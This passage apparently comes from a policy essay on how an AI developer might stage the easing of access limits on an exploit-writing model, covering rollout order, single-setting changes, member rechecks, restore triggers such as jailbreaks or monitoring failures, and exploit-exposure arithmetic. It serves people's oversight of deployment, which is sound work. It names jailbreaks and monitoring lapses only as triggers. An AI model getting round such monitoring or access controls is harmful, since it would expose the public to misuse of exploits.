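The reviewers should see the detection rate next to the incident count, since a report of no incidents means little if monitoring could have missed them. They should also ask what evidence would have made them keep the limit. If nobody can name any, they have already decided to lift it and are only deciding when.

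They should then loosen first whatever they can most easily tighten again. Raising a usage cap for existing members comes early, because the developer knows those members and can lower the cap within minutes. Offering finished results through a product comes before direct access, as it did with Mythos 5. The developer can then admit new members in batches, starting on monitored channels. Reducing the monitoring comes later, because it leaves weaker evidence for every subsequent decision. Publishing the weights comes last, if at all, because no later review can reverse it.

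Each step should change only one setting. In October Anthropic introduced new tiers, opened Mythos to applicants and loosened safeguards for some kinds of work, all at the same time. If misuse had risen in November, the company would have struggled to tell which change was responsible. Changing one setting at a time is slower, so a developer whose head start is running out may reasonably combine changes for members it already trusts.

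Existing members also need to be checked again. Anthropic moved Glasswing members into its top tier without requiring them to reapply for current models. The power companies and software makers in the group therefore kept their access without a gap, but some of them had passed their original checks six months earlier, when the programme was newer. A developer could recheck such members within a month or two without interrupting their access.

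The developer should also write down what would bring the limit back. For the exploit-writing model, the triggers might be one confirmed attack that depended on the model, two stolen accounts in a month, a jailbreak that the developer cannot fix within a week, or a monitoring failure that lasts more than a day. Published rules tend to be vaguer. Anthropic's verification terms, for instance, leave the decision to the company's sole discretion, which keeps it free to act but leaves members unable to tell what would end access for the whole tier.

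Tightening should need less agreement than easing. A single on-call manager could restore the previous limit at once, and the full group would then have a week to confirm or cancel her decision. In a false alarm, members would lose a few days of work. To limit that loss, she should reverse only the most recent easing and leave earlier ones in place, unless the incident shows that they were mistakes too. The developer should also rehearse restoring a limit so that it finds any delays before an emergency, such as a reseller's system that takes two days to apply the change.

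Restoring a limit stops new requests but does not erase exploits that the model has already written. If 100 new members can each get ten exploits a day and the developer takes three days to notice a problem, the members could have up to 3,000 exploits by the time it acts. With 20 new members, the figure would be 600. A developer that takes longer to detect problems should therefore ease the limit in smaller steps.
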